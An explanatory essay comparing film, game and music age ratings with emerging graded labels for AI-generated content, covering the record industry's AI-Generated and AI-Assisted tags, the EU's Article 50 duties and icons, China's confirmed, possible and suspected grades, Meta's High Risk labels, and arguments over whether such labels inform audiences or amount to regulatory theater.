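# What film and game age ratings predict about graded labels for AI-generated content

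## How age ratings and graded AI labels work

An age rating is a grade for the age at which a film, game or television program is suitable, such as PG-13 for an American film or PEGI 16 for a European video game. Ratings boards, companies and governments have rated entertainment this way for decades, mostly to help parents choose. Over the past few years, governments, trade bodies and online platforms have started to label content made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Many of these labels have a single level, so a work either has an AI mark or doesn't. Graded AI labels have two or more levels. The record industry now separates "AI-Generated" recordings from "AI-Assisted" ones, China grades how sure a platform is that AI made a post, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a special label for manipulated content that is likely to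 deceive the public.

Supporters expect graded AI labels to inform audiences, while skeptics suspect that the labels mostly let industry and regulators appear to act. People have argued about film and game ratings in much the same terms, and researchers have had time to measure how consistently raters grade, whether shops and cinemas follow the grades, and what parents make of them. How far those findings apply to AI labels depends on how similarly the two kinds of label work.

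### The age grade and the content descriptor

Most media ratings have two parts, an age grade and a content descriptor. The descriptor is a short phrase or symbol for what the work contains, such as "strong language", "blood and gore", or, on a Dutch DVD, a picture of a spider for frightening scenes.

A grade is an overall judgement, and a descriptor is closer to the evidence for it. A grade combines violence, sex, swearing and other content into one ordered scale. This makes it quick to use and easy to apply at a till, where a cashier needs only a birth date, but it hides the reason for the rating. A parent who is relaxed about swearing but strict about violence learns little from a PG-13 alone. The US film board issued grades without reasons for more than twenty years, and only began publishing its reasons in 1990, at first for R-rated films.

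Some grades are advice and others are restrictions. PG-13 is a warning to parents, but a ten-year-old can still see the film alone. An R rating means that anyone under 17 needs to be with an adult. A British 18 rating admits only people 18 or over.

Boards also differ in how they turn content into a grade. Under the Dutch system, the most severe category sets the age, so a gentle film with one realistic beating is rated for the beating. The US film board votes on the film as a whole but also has a few specific rules. For example, a second use of the harshest sexual swear word normally makes the film an R, although the raters can overrule this by a two-thirds vote.

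### Five ways to assign a rating

| System | Grades | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US film board (1968) | G, PG, PG-13, R, NC-17 | A panel of parents, by vote |
| ESRB, US games (1994) | E, E10+, T, M, AO | Trained raters, from material the publisher sends |
| BBFC, UK film and video (1912) | U, PG, 12A or 12, 15, 18, R18 | The board's own examiners |
| Kijkwijzer, Dutch film and television (2001) | All ages, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 | Coders inside companies, through a questionnaire |
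| IARC, apps and digital games (2013) | Those of each participating rating authority | Software, from the maker's answers |
| Parental Advisory, US music (1990) | One mark, no age | The record company |

In 1968 the Hollywood studios' trade association and the theater owners replaced a code that had banned certain content with a system that graded it. The raters are parents who do not work in film. They watch the whole film, discuss it and vote. Distributors fund the board through the fees they pay to have films rated. A distributor who dislikes a rating can cut the film and resubmit it, appeal, or release it unrated, though many theaters will not show unrated films.

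The American games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. It follows the same model as the film board, except that its raters mostly see what the publisher has chosen to disclose instead of the whole work. Raters can't play every path of a sixty-hour game, so the publisher fills in a detailed questionnaire and sends in footage of the most extreme content. Trained raters watch the footage and recommend a rating, and staff later play some of the released games as a check.

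The film industry created the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912, but it is now an independent non-profit body whose own employees view the films and apply published guidelines. It revises the guidelines every few years after asking the public what is suitable at each age. Companies still pay it a fee for each title. Its ratings have more legal force than those in the United States. Local councils license film showings and nearly always follow the BBFC, and shops may not sell most films on disc without its certificate.

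Dutch broadcasters and film distributors rate their own products through Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"). An employee who has taken the system's training watches the program and answers fixed questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and coarse language, such as whether the violence is realistic and whether injuries are visible. Software works out the age rating and the pictograms from the answers, so the coder never picks an age. An institute called NICAM runs the scheme, and the Dutch media regulator supervises NICAM.

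**A maker's questionnaire.** The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) system assigns ratings without a human coder. A developer who uploads a game or app to a participating store answers one online questionnaire, and software applies each rating authority's rules to the answers. Within minutes and at no charge, the developer gets an ESRB rating for America, a PEGI rating for most of Europe and other ratings elsewhere. The authorities check some of the results later and can correct them. Such a rating is called a self-declaration because it rests on what the maker or uploader states about the work.

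**The publisher's own sticker.** The Parental Advisory mark on music is the simplest of all. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) agreed to warnings in 1985, under pressure from a campaign by politicians' wives, and brought in a standard design in 1990. The record company decides, with the artist, whether a release deserves it. There is no board, no age and no descriptor beyond "explicit content". (American television networks also rate their own programs, but they use a full scale of ages, with letters for violence, sex and language.)

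These differences are largely due to volume. A panel can watch every film because there are only a few hundred a year. App stores receive far more titles than any panel could review, so the maker fills out a form. The volume of AI content on social media is much higher still, so its labels rely mainly on self-declaration and software.

### Grading the amount of AI

The record industry has made the clearest attempt to grade how much AI went into a work. On 10 July 2026 IFPI, the global trade body for record companies, announced two voluntary labels together with the RIAA (which owns the Parental Advisory mark), several associations of independent record companies, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines a recording as "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary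 portion of the creative elements of the recording". An AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, or a track made wholly from prompts is enough to qualify. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if it "was created substantially by humans and expresses human creativity" but AI supplied some of the expressive elements. For this label, humans must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

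An AI lead vocal is enough to get a track labeled "AI-Generated", much as a single swear word can raise an American film's rating. A songwriter who writes a song, plays every instrument and uses an AI voice for the singing gets that label, though she did most of the work. A band that performs a song written entirely by AI gets no label, because the scheme doesn't cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art. Many tracks' labels will also depend on which instrumental part is "key" and which instruments are "primary", terms that IFPI's guidelines don't define. Any scale with a cut-off has such problems, including film ratings, but film boards have raters who discuss borderline cases together, while the music scheme names nobody to do that.

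Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the suggested icons, an upper-case "AI" for generated recordings and a lower-case "ai" for assisted ones, and aptly likens them to explicit-lyrics labels. Use is voluntary, and streaming services are meant to receive the information as metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies a track. IFPI promised the labels for "the near future" but gave no date.

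The European Union's three icons also sort content by how much AI contributed. They come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up for companies subject to the EU's AI Act. The code presents them as one optional icon in three variants. According to the law blog PayTechLaw, the basic icon is for any deepfake, or any published text the law covers, that AI helped make. The "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting. The "partially AI-modified" icon is for existing human-made content altered with AI.

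Those last two descriptions leave a gap between them. Suppose a producer generates a video with AI and then adds a narration in her own voice. The video is not fully generated, because the narration is human-made, but "modified" is an odd word for it, because it did not start out as human-made footage. The fallback seems to be the basic icon, which gives the least information.

The experts had trouble with this distinction from the start. The European Commission reported that the code's second draft had "completely removed" a taxonomy that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The final version restored a similar distinction as an option. Companies that sign the code must use the letters "AI", but the words "generated" and "modified" are only encouraged, according to a Bird & Bird legal analysis reported by the marketing trade site PPC Land. One reason the lawyers suggested is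 that "generated" may imply that a work has no human author, and such a work may have no copyright, so a compulsory choice between the two words could cost a publisher money. In the Commission's user tests, people did better when the basic icon came with a text label such as "modified".

### Grading certainty

China's labels instead grade how good the evidence is that content is AI-generated. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, put the first duty on companies that run AI generators. These companies must add labels that people can perceive, such as text on an image or a spoken notice in audio. They must also write an invisible label into the file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number. The invisible label is a provenance signal, meaning metadata or a hidden watermark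 that records how a file was made.

Platforms that carry other people's posts then have to go through a sequence of checks:

1. The platform looks for the invisible label in the metadata. If it is there, the platform adds a notice that the content is AI-generated.
2. If the metadata has no such label but the user who posts the content declares it as AI-generated, the notice must warn that the content might be.
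3. If neither exists but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must call the content suspected AI-generated.

*China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, lists three grades: confirmed, possible and suspected. The platform must record the grade in the file's metadata so that it can stay with the file when the file moves to another platform.

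The order is a little strange. A user who admits to having used AI gets only "possible", although few people have any reason to admit this falsely, while machine-written metadata gets full certainty. The order makes more sense as a ranking of how much the platform has been able to verify, but an ordinary reader will not know that, and would probably have trouble saying whether "possible" or "suspected" is the stronger word.

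The Measures also let a user ask the AI company for a file without the visible label. The company may supply it if it has explained the user's own duty to label and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The grades don't reflect how much of a work is AI-generated, so a film made entirely with AI and a photograph with one synthetic face can both be graded "confirmed".

Platforms apply two of the three Chinese grades without a declaration from the uploader, when they find AI metadata or detect traces of AI generation. The middle grade is based on the uploader's own declaration.

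### Grading the risk of deception

Meta uses three labels: "AI Info", "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, complains that its own decisions are the only detailed public description of these labels. Film boards publish their criteria, but outsiders learned Meta's through a series of appeals.

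Meta's AI Info label is a process label, which describes how content was made. Meta applies it automatically to still images whose metadata shows that AI created them, and relies on users to declare realistic video and audio. The label's placement also depends on how AI was used. According to Meta's help page, the label appears on the post itself if AI created the image, but if AI only modified it, the information is in a menu that viewers have to open.

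The High Risk label is a harm label, meaning it warns that content may mislead, however the content was made. The content must be especially likely to mislead people, in a way that matters, about a subject of public importance, and there must be reliable signs that someone created or altered it digitally, with or without AI. In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Oversight Board held that a video should have carried the label. The video showed a real crowd at a protest in Serbia, but someone had added a caption and chanting so that it looked like a rally in the Netherlands for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. The High Risk AI label has the same two conditions and also requires reliable signs that AI was used to create or alter the content.

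Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply either of the High Risk labels, and only after a person has reviewed the post. This is the closest thing in AI labeling to a film board, and it has the same problem with volume, except that Meta has far more material to review. The Oversight Board reviewed a case about an AI-made video of wrecked buildings, posted during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as live footage from Haifa. No reviewer at Meta looked at the video until the Board chose the case, and Meta decided that too much time had passed by then for a label to matter. The Board disagreed and ruled that the video should have had the High Risk AI label.

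The label's only effect is that anyone who tries to share the post sees a warning first. It does not by itself reduce the post's reach. Some members of the Board thought this too weak in wartime and wanted such posts demoted as well, so that fewer people would see them.

### What Article 50 requires

The record industry's labels are voluntary and Meta's are company policy, while China's are required by law. The EU has a law and a set of grades, but the law does not include the grades.

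Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*, places two duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and two on deployers, who use the systems professionally. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorization on them. They must also disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a deepfake or a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This disclosure must be clear and come no later than a person's first exposure to the content.

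The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as content that meets three conditions: it closely resembles a person, object, place or event; that subject exists or plausibly could; and the content would falsely appear authentic to its audience. The third condition depends on what the audience expects, so ordinary special effects in a feature film do not normally count. Deepfakes must carry a disclosure that people can see or hear without any tool, in addition to the machine-readable mark.

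The exemptions matter at least as much as the duties:

- Private individuals are outside the Act. Somebody who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media has no duty under Article 50. Somebody who regularly earns money that way does.
- Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) "strongly encouraged" them to preserve existing marks, which is not a duty.
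- Text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed its substance and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check does not count as review.
- Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still owe a disclosure, but only in a manner that does not spoil the work.
- Uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt, and AI that merely assists with standard editing need not mark its output.

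Content made before 2 August 2026 needs no label, and providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The first two exemptions exclude much of what people see online. A hobbyist's fake war video on a large platform can fall outside the deployer's duty because the hobbyist is a private person and the platform is only a host. Only the invisible mark would remain, if the tool's provider added one and nobody has removed it.

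Article 50 requires a deployer to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", and a single notice without levels satisfies that. The EU icons that separate full generation from partial modification are optional, so a company may instead design its own label or write a sentence. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* adds, from the Commission's guidance, that using an icon does not by itself prove compliance.

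### What a viewer can check

A film rating is a claim about something the viewer is about to see. A father who takes his daughter to a PG-13 film rated for "brief strong language" will know afterward whether the language was brief. Other parents may disagree with him about whether the rating is too lenient, but they are all judging the same film, and any critic or researcher can watch it and count the swear words. Even content that a maker conceals from the raters remains in the product. In 2005 a programmer found a disabled sex scene in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which the ESRB had rated M without knowing about the scene. Within weeks the board raised the rating to AO, adults only.

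An AI label is usually a claim about how a work was made. Listeners can't be sure whether a human sang the lead vocal on a track, even after playing it repeatedly. Economists call this a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Whether a carrot is organic is another example, and inspectors visit organic farms to check.

Other evidence can partly substitute for an inspector. AI output sometimes has visible flaws, such as the white birds that flew unrealistically through the Haifa video. Provenance signals can show whether AI was used if they survive, but the Oversight Board pointed out that not every AI tool adds the necessary metadata and that users can easily remove it before posting. Missing metadata is therefore not evidence that a human made the work. Harm labels are easier to check than process labels because part of what they warn about can be observed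 in the world. Agence France-Presse fact-checkers had already rated a very similar video false, and anyone in Haifa could have checked for themselves.

This difference matters most for self-declaration. A studio that seeks a milder rating knows that audiences will see the film and can judge the rating for themselves. An uploader who passes off a synthetic video as real doesn't face that check, yet is the person asked to declare that the video is AI-generated. The Facebook page that posted the Haifa video presented itself as a news outlet, and the Board saw no chance that its owner would have revealed the deception by ticking Meta's AI box.

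## Three views of what graded AI labels would do

Hardly anyone who writes about AI labels expects deceivers to label their content honestly, but people disagree about how useful graded labels would still be. Supporters think the labels would let honest makers tell audiences something they want to know. Skeptics think they would mostly let companies and lawmakers look active. Other critics accept that labels can work but object to grading content by how much AI it contains. They think people need to know whether content misleads them, and that the amount of AI is a poor measure of that.

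Few of these writers had graded AI labels in mind. Many were discussing AI labels with a single level, and the best-known skeptics were discussing mortgage forms and medical consent, so some of the arguments don't fit graded labels exactly.

### The case that grades inform

The supporters' case draws on the record industry, on media researchers and on an essay about AI regulation. In steps, it goes like this:

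1. Audiences want to know whether and how a maker used AI, and they can't tell for themselves.
2. Makers use AI to very different degrees, so a single "AI-generated" label gives the wrong idea of much of what it covers.
3. A few standard marks can show the degree at a glance, as film ratings and the explicit-lyrics mark do for content.
4. Honest makers gain from labels, because audiences reward makers they can trust.
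5. Graded labels therefore let audiences choose and leave makers free to use AI, without anyone banning anything.

Listeners seem to want to know when music is made with AI. Vikki Oakley and Mitch Glazier, who run IFPI and the RIAA, began their joint statement on AI labels for music with the claim that "fans want to know whether and how generative AI has been used". A survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos supports this claim. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*, 97% of the 9,000 listeners surveyed could not tell AI songs from human-made ones, and 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-made tracks. Deezer has a stake in this, since it already tags AI music. The 80% figure supports a label for fully AI-made tracks, but not necessarily two grades of label.

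Professionals can also have trouble telling whether AI made something. Smithsonian magazine describes a cover of "Like a Prayer" that was high in the Australian charts in 2026 and had more than 35 million Spotify streams while musicians and producers there were still wondering whether AI had made it.

The argument for several levels comes mainly from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) compares an article that a person wrote and lightly edited with AI to one that a chatbot wrote from a short prompt. A generic "AI-generated" label treats the two alike. Research suggests that readers who see this label assume AI wrote the whole article, so a label meant to provide transparency misinforms them about the first. Miotto and Helberger had already made this point to the drafters of the EU's code of practice,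 and called the first draft's taxonomy of AI uses "a valuable and welcome choice". The final code includes only an optional version of the taxonomy.

These researchers are cautious supporters who want more than two icons. They suggest replacing the bare warning with a "quality label" that also tells people what safeguards the maker had in place, such as human review or editorial standards. They acknowledge that in some studies more detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust, and that in others people ignored long notices. They want designers to test any icon on users first. Helberger and colleagues add that a label gives people little power unless they can act on it, for instance by filtering AI content out of their feeds.

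Journalists compared the new tags to the Parental Advisory mark, which IFPI's announcement does not mention. The comparison is easy to make because the tags would sit on a track much as the "explicit" marker does now. A month earlier Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, had asked for something like this in an op-ed called "Label the Slop". He argued that Spotify and Apple already show a standard explicit-content marker on each track and could make an AI marker just as obvious. The explicit mark is a good precedent for where a label should go and how it should look, but a weaker one for grades, because it has only one level and a listener who doubts it can play the song.

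In *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* (2026), film journalist Anthony Kaufman starts from the graded film ratings that Hollywood introduced in 1968, when studios wanted to escape censorship and win back a younger audience. He calls the ratings "always a faulty system" but thinks they have served their main purpose.

Supporters also have to explain why makers would take part. Glazier told the Wall Street Journal that plenty of fans are happy with AI music as long as they can tell when a real person is involved. He called transparency "the best way to have it both ways", since artists can then use AI as they like. An essay on ProMarket, a site of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, makes an economic argument. It says developers know far more about their products than customers do, so customers will go to firms that can credibly show their products are reliable. Firms that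 can't will lose business, even without a ban.

On that basis, the essay proposes a voluntary rating system modeled on Hollywood's that would rate AI systems rather than the songs or videos people make with them. A developer would submit a chatbot to an independent evaluator and might receive a category such as "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" or "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". The essay responds to a wave of state legislation that came after two teenagers who had used AI companions for long periods died by suicide. Illinois has banned some kinds of AI therapy, for example, and California's legislature passed rules for children's AI companions, which the governor vetoed. The essay warns that a small company cannot afford to make a different version of its product for each state.

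The essay also acknowledges that the scheme could turn into "self-serving certification theater" and proposes several safeguards. The rating body would publish its criteria, and outside auditors and consumer groups would review its methods and results. State attorneys general would monitor the rating body and use existing laws against deceptive business practices to pursue companies that lied about a rating. A council of developers, regulators, academics and consumer advocates, serving staggered terms, would run the rating body. One model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and whose industry, environmental and community members each have a share of the vote and must agree.

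The American film board has no such council. The studios' trade association runs it, and the essay credits its success to public accountability and to the studios' concern for their reputations. So the proposal uses the film ratings' reputation to support a body that would be set up quite differently. Its safeguards could get in the way if film ratings work well because the industry runs them, but would be an improvement if the ratings work well despite that.

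### The case that labels are mostly theater

The word "theater" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) uses the term "security theater" for precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them better. His examples include the National Guard troops the government posted in American airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. Another is the color-coded scale of terrorist threat levels, which was itself a graded label. Schneier argues that security theater happens because frightened people want somebody to do something, and the measures that work, such as intelligence and police investigation, are mostly invisible.

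Regulatory theater is the same thing in law and industry codes, a measure that shows visible action but changes little of what it is supposed to change. The argument that graded AI labels belong in this category has six steps:

1. Lawmakers and companies like disclosure because it is cheap, visible and hard to oppose, so its popularity is no evidence that it works.
2. A label changes something only if a long series of people each do their part.
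3. Makers who intend to deceive drop out at the start.
4. Audiences drop out at the end, because they meet too many notices to attend to them.
5. If an industry runs its own scheme, outsiders struggle to see how it grades and cannot make it improve.
6. The label reassures people anyway, so it may leave them worse off than no label would.

Much of the theory comes from two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who write about mandated disclosure, in which the law requires one party to give another standard information before a decision, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, as quoted in Ben-Shahar (2014), opens by suggesting that mandated disclosure may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American ...".

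*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) explains why lawmakers keep requiring disclosure. It costs the government almost nothing, and it appeals both to people who want free markets and to people who want individuals to decide for themselves. Companies rarely fight it, because the alternative may be a harsher rule. It also lets lawmakers "be seen to have acted". The Truth in Lending Act, the template for later disclosure laws on consumer credit, passed the US Senate by 92 votes to none and became law in 1968, the year Hollywood began to rate films. When a disclosure law fails, lawmakers tend to conclude that the form needs better wording or more content, rather than question the method.

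The professors argue that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, the people who must disclose and the people who must read. For a graded AI label, roughly, the uploader would have to declare the AI or software would have to detect it, and somebody would have to pick the right level. The label would then have to survive reposting, and a viewer would have to notice it, understand the level and do something different as a result.

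If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The 80% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows why evidence that one step goes well does not impress skeptics. Supporters can reply that a cheap label that works a quarter of the time is still worth having, which is true if it does no damage the rest of the time.

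Ben-Shahar and Schneider use the term "overload problem" for disclosures that hold more than anyone can absorb. Two short labels hardly risk that. The accumulation problem fits AI labels much better: each notice may be fine on its own, but people meet too many of them. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used experiments to design a simpler mortgage form. The form did well in the lab, but someone borrowing to buy a house receives it as one of at least 50 forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture where every lawmaker grazes a little and nobody looks after the land. Simpler forms and numerical scores don't solve this, and both are on their long list of things regulators have already tried.

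Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, expects that people who constantly see AI labels will get used to them and stop responding even to the important ones. Grades could help if people learn to skip the lower grade and pay attention to the higher one. But the lower grade would also put labels on works that would otherwise have none, such as a song with a human singer and a few AI-generated strings in the background, which would give people more labels to tune out.

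*In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, gave visible labels and spoken warnings a low rating, partly because bad actors can easily get around them. The photography site Fstoppers makes a harsher version of this complaint in *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* (2026). It argues that when labels are optional, honest people use them and dishonest people leave their work unmarked among genuine photographs. Viewers who have learned that unlabeled means real would then trust unlabeled images more than they did before there were any labels.

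In *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues had already called this possibility the implied authenticity effect. They drew on fact-checking research in which warnings on some posts made unmarked posts look more credible, even when those were untrustworthy. This effect is the most important step in the skeptics' case, because without it a weak label would waste effort but do no harm.

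Other critics focus on industry-run ratings. The American film board, CARA, disclosed only limited details of how it assesses films until 2025, when it put online a new parents' guide that Deseret News (2025) called "uncharacteristically transparent". Kaufman, who was writing about problems with the ratings as early as 1998, complains of double standards between sex and violence and an unfair burden on independent filmmakers. CARA describes its system as "the gold standard of voluntary industry self-regulation". If the critics are right, labels that record companies and platforms write for themselves will have similar faults, and may also help to hold off stricter laws.

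Ben-Shahar and Schneider's theory concerns only disclosure that the law requires, so it covers Article 50 and China's labeling rules but not the record industry's voluntary scheme or Meta's labels. They also accept that information sometimes helps people decide. They think well of "information intermediaries", who digest complicated facts and pass on advice, and doubt that these need a disclosure law to do so. A film board is rather like an intermediary, since it reduces a whole film to a grade and a few words for parents. An uploader who ticks a box does not do this work, so the theory could be right about AI labels and still have little to say against film ratings.

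Other scholars think the theory is too sweeping even for disclosure laws. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two professors ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb concluded more mildly that the best design for disclosure was still to be determined.

Schneier (2007) defends security theater in some cases. *In Praise of Security Theater* describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborns to prevent abduction. The risk of abduction was about 1 in 375,000, so the tags did little for the babies' safety, but they calmed mothers who were more afraid than they needed to be. Theater is harmful when it makes people feel safer than they are, but it can be useful when it corrects an exaggerated fear.

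By this standard, the effect of AI labels depends on what audiences believed beforehand. A system that makes people trust unlabeled content more might bring them closer to the truth if they suspect a lot of genuine footage of being fake, but it would do harm if they already believe fakes too readily. A single platform probably has both kinds of people, which makes the skeptics' sixth step harder to test.

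### The case that the grade measures the wrong thing

Wittenberg and colleagues (the others are Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, all then at MIT) begin by asking what an AI label is for. It could tell people how someone made a piece of content, or it could make the content less likely to mislead them. These goals call for different labels, and many proposals never choose between them. The argument against grading the amount of AI follows from there:

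1. People ask for AI labels largely because they fear that synthetic media will mislead the public.
2. Plenty of AI content misleads nobody, and plenty of misleading content involves no AI.
3. A finer scale does not solve this, because one altered word can change the meaning of a whole recording.
4. Audiences treat an AI label as a hint that content is false, so it costs truthful AI content some of its credibility.
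5. Any grade should therefore say how likely the content is to mislead.

The brief gives everyday examples of the mismatch. A woman uses AI to remove strangers from the background of a family photo, which deceives nobody. A man deceives people by using ordinary editing software to splice real footage together so that it appears out of context. Researchers call content like his a "cheapfake", and according to the brief it may do as much damage as a wholly synthetic video. The Duterte video that the Oversight Board reviewed was a cheapfake.

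Claire Leibowicz, who leads work on media integrity at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, has the best argument against grades in particular. In July 2024, the day after President Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign, people shared a deepfake in which he cursed his opponents under a fake PBS NewsHour label. In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, Leibowicz (2024) imagines a version in which AI supplied only one word, a profanity. That version would misrepresent Biden just as badly, but it would get the lowest grade or none on a scale that measures the amount of AI.

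Meta had moved toward such a scale that same summer. Users had objected when minor edits, such as extending a background with an AI tool, triggered its "Made with AI" label on photos. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested it would consider the amount of AI editing. Leibowicz thinks this replaced one poor test with another.

Some European and American policy groups have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. The think tank interface points out that the deepfake rule in Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception and manipulation, and wants the EU's labeling guidance to consider those risks. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues against singling out AI content at all and recommends that governments instead build trust in online content in general.

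The evidence on how people read labels is mixed, but it gives this camp some support. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with misleading AI images in which process labels and harm labels both reduced belief. Process labels can apparently have some of the same effect as harm labels, at least when the content is misleading.

The same researchers still give three reasons to use process labels. People may have an interest in knowing where content comes from. It is often easier to establish how someone made a video than whether its message is true. And many people distrust fact-checkers, so they may accept a neutral statement about AI use more readily than a verdict on what is true. Leibowicz adds that lawmakers like process labels because they don't give a few large platforms more power to judge what is true.

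Harm labels need someone to judge the harm. At Meta, nobody did this for the fake Haifa video until the Oversight Board stepped in. Leibowicz suggests Community Notes, which lets more than 100,000 users on X add context to posts. A note appears only if raters from different sides of the political spectrum find it helpful. This spreads the power to judge, but posts the two sides cannot agree on get no note, and those may be the posts that need one most.

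Film ratings support the case for harm labels better than they support the record industry's case. A PG-13 rating doesn't depend on how the studio made the film, so an explosion counts toward it whether it was real or computer-generated. Raters grade what is on the screen and how it might affect a child. The ProMarket categories work the same way, since "child-safe" describes what a chatbot is suitable for. AI labels modeled closely on film ratings would grade the risk to the audience and leave out the amount of AI. Film raters have an easier job, however, because they need to agree on how violent a scene is but never have to find out whether the events in it happened.

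The harm-label argument is weakest for music. A synthetic singer is likely to mislead listeners only about who sang, not about a war or an election. Who sang is a question about process, so "AI-Generated" gives fans who care whether a human performed a song the information they need, and a harm label would add nothing. The supporters' best examples come from music and the harm-label camp's come from news and politics, so they would disagree less if each side limited its argument to the fields its examples come from.

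### Where the three views part

What remains in dispute is mostly factual, and film, game and television ratings have been around long enough for researchers to have studied the same facts about them. Each camp would have reason to change its mind if the evidence turned out as follows:

| Question | Against supporters of graded AI labels | Against skeptics | Against advocates of harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
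| Do graders apply the grades alike? | The same work often gets different grades, or a grade loosens over the years | Outside checks mostly confirm the grades, even when makers fill in the forms | Graders agree on how much AI a work contains but not on whether it misleads |
| Do they apply them at all? | Most works that qualify carry no label, or sellers ignore it | Coverage is high, including among makers with a motive to hide AI | Process labels reach most AI content, while harm labels reach few misleading posts |
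| Do people understand and use them? | People confuse the levels, or understand them and choose as before | People still notice the labels after long exposure and act on them | People read process labels as neutral facts and judge truth as well as before |
| Who controls them? | The bodies that write the grades bend them to suit their members | Industry bodies often grade against their members' interests, or outsiders make them improve | Harm judgements draw distrust or political pressure that process labels escape |

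The direction of disagreement between makers and independent checkers matters more than the fact that they disagree, since every scale has borderline cases. If the disagreement is random, the questions are probably unclear and can be rewritten. If the makers' grades are nearly always milder, the skeptics are more likely right that makers grade in their own interest. For AI labels, the milder grade will often be "AI-Assisted", since record companies may lose listeners who want a human singer.

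**Coverage.** Supporters and skeptics disagree about how much coverage there will be and what partial coverage would do. An unrated film is usually recognizable as unrated, because cinemas and stores display the ratings of the others. An unlabeled video may be human-made or AI-made without disclosure, and it looks the same either way. Coverage of 60% would therefore be a fair start for film ratings, but for AI labels it could strengthen the implied authenticity effect. Little is lost if the missing 40% consists of harmless clips by people who forgot to tick a box, but 60% coverage is not reassuring if most of the fake war footage is unlabeled.

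**Understanding and use.** Surveys in which people say that labels help them cannot show whether supporters or skeptics are right. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports that 91% of parents believe film ratings help them choose better. Supporters would expect such a figure if the ratings work, but so would skeptics, who see ratings as theater that makes people feel better. Better evidence would show whether parents know what PG-13 permits, and whether their children watch different films as a result. AI labels could be tested in a similar way, but their supporters don't all want the same result. Glazier would be satisfied if fans knew what they were hearing, and would be pleased if they kept listening. A lawmaker worried about election deepfakes needs viewers to stop believing the video. A label that people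 notice but that doesn't change their behavior could therefore succeed in music and still fail in politics.

**Control.** Skeptics expect capture, in which an industry steers the body that is supposed to check it. The clearest evidence against them would be a body that regularly makes decisions that its members dislike and that cost them money. The ESRB's move of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to adults-only looks like one such decision, although the board acted after an outsider had found the hidden scene. Supporters can concede that an industry wrote the grades and still argue that they are useful to parents or listeners, as Kaufman does about film. Harm labels also carry the risk that the labeler will abuse its power. A government or platform that decides which war videos are misleading will be much more tempted to do so than a panel that counts swear words, and the people it rules against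 will have good reason to question its authority.

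## Whether grades are applied alike and keep their meaning

A grade is useful if two graders would give it to the same work and if it still means the same thing ten years later. Researchers who study film ratings have mostly tested the second condition, by comparing old films with newer ones that have the same rating. AI labels are too new for that comparison, but a team of auditors has measured how often trained people agree about what counts as AI content, and anyone can test the wording of the new music labels by applying it to a song.

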